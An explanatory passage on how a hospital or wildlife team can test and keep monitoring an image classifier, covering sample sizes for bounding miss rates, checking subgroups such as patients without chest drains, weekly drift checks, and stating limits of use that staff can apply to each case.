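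A hospital must test the model on the kind of cases its claim covers. To show that the model misses fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs, the hospital needs to test it on 59 patients with a collapsed lung and find no misses. If 20 of the next 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the hospital can then expect the model to miss at most one. It needs a similar test on patients without a collapsed lung to limit the false alarm rate, and the harm formula combines the two rates. The hospital should also separately test patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain, since an average over all collapsed lungs could again hide misses among these untreated patients. If the hospital can't find enough cases, it can still use the model as a second reader, but it shouldn't claim to know that the miss rate is low.

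A test before release measures accuracy under the site's conditions at that time. Scanners, patients and seasons change, and a supplier may update the model, so someone has to keep checking. Suppose a wildlife team labels 20 random, independent photographs a week from a camera where accuracy is normally 90%, and investigates if the model gets at least six wrong. If accuracy stays at 90%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 88 weeks. If accuracy drops to 70%, the team has a 58% chance of noticing in any given week and a 93% chance within three weeks.

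The sample has to include cases the model classified as negative. If a hospital examines only the patients the model flagged, it will learn about false alarms but not about missed disease. Some diagnoses also take months to confirm, during which the model could go on missing patients, so the hospital needs a second check in the meantime.

Finally, the claim needs a stated limit of use that staff can apply to each case as it arrives. One such limit is "not for ruling out a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain", since staff can see whether there is a drain. They couldn't apply "not for unusual patients", because nobody can say in advance who counts as unusual. A wildlife team could accept automatic labels for deer in daylight colour photographs from the twelve cameras it has tested, and send infrared pictures and everything from other cameras to a person. The team can then add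 cameras one at a time as tests at their sites succeed.
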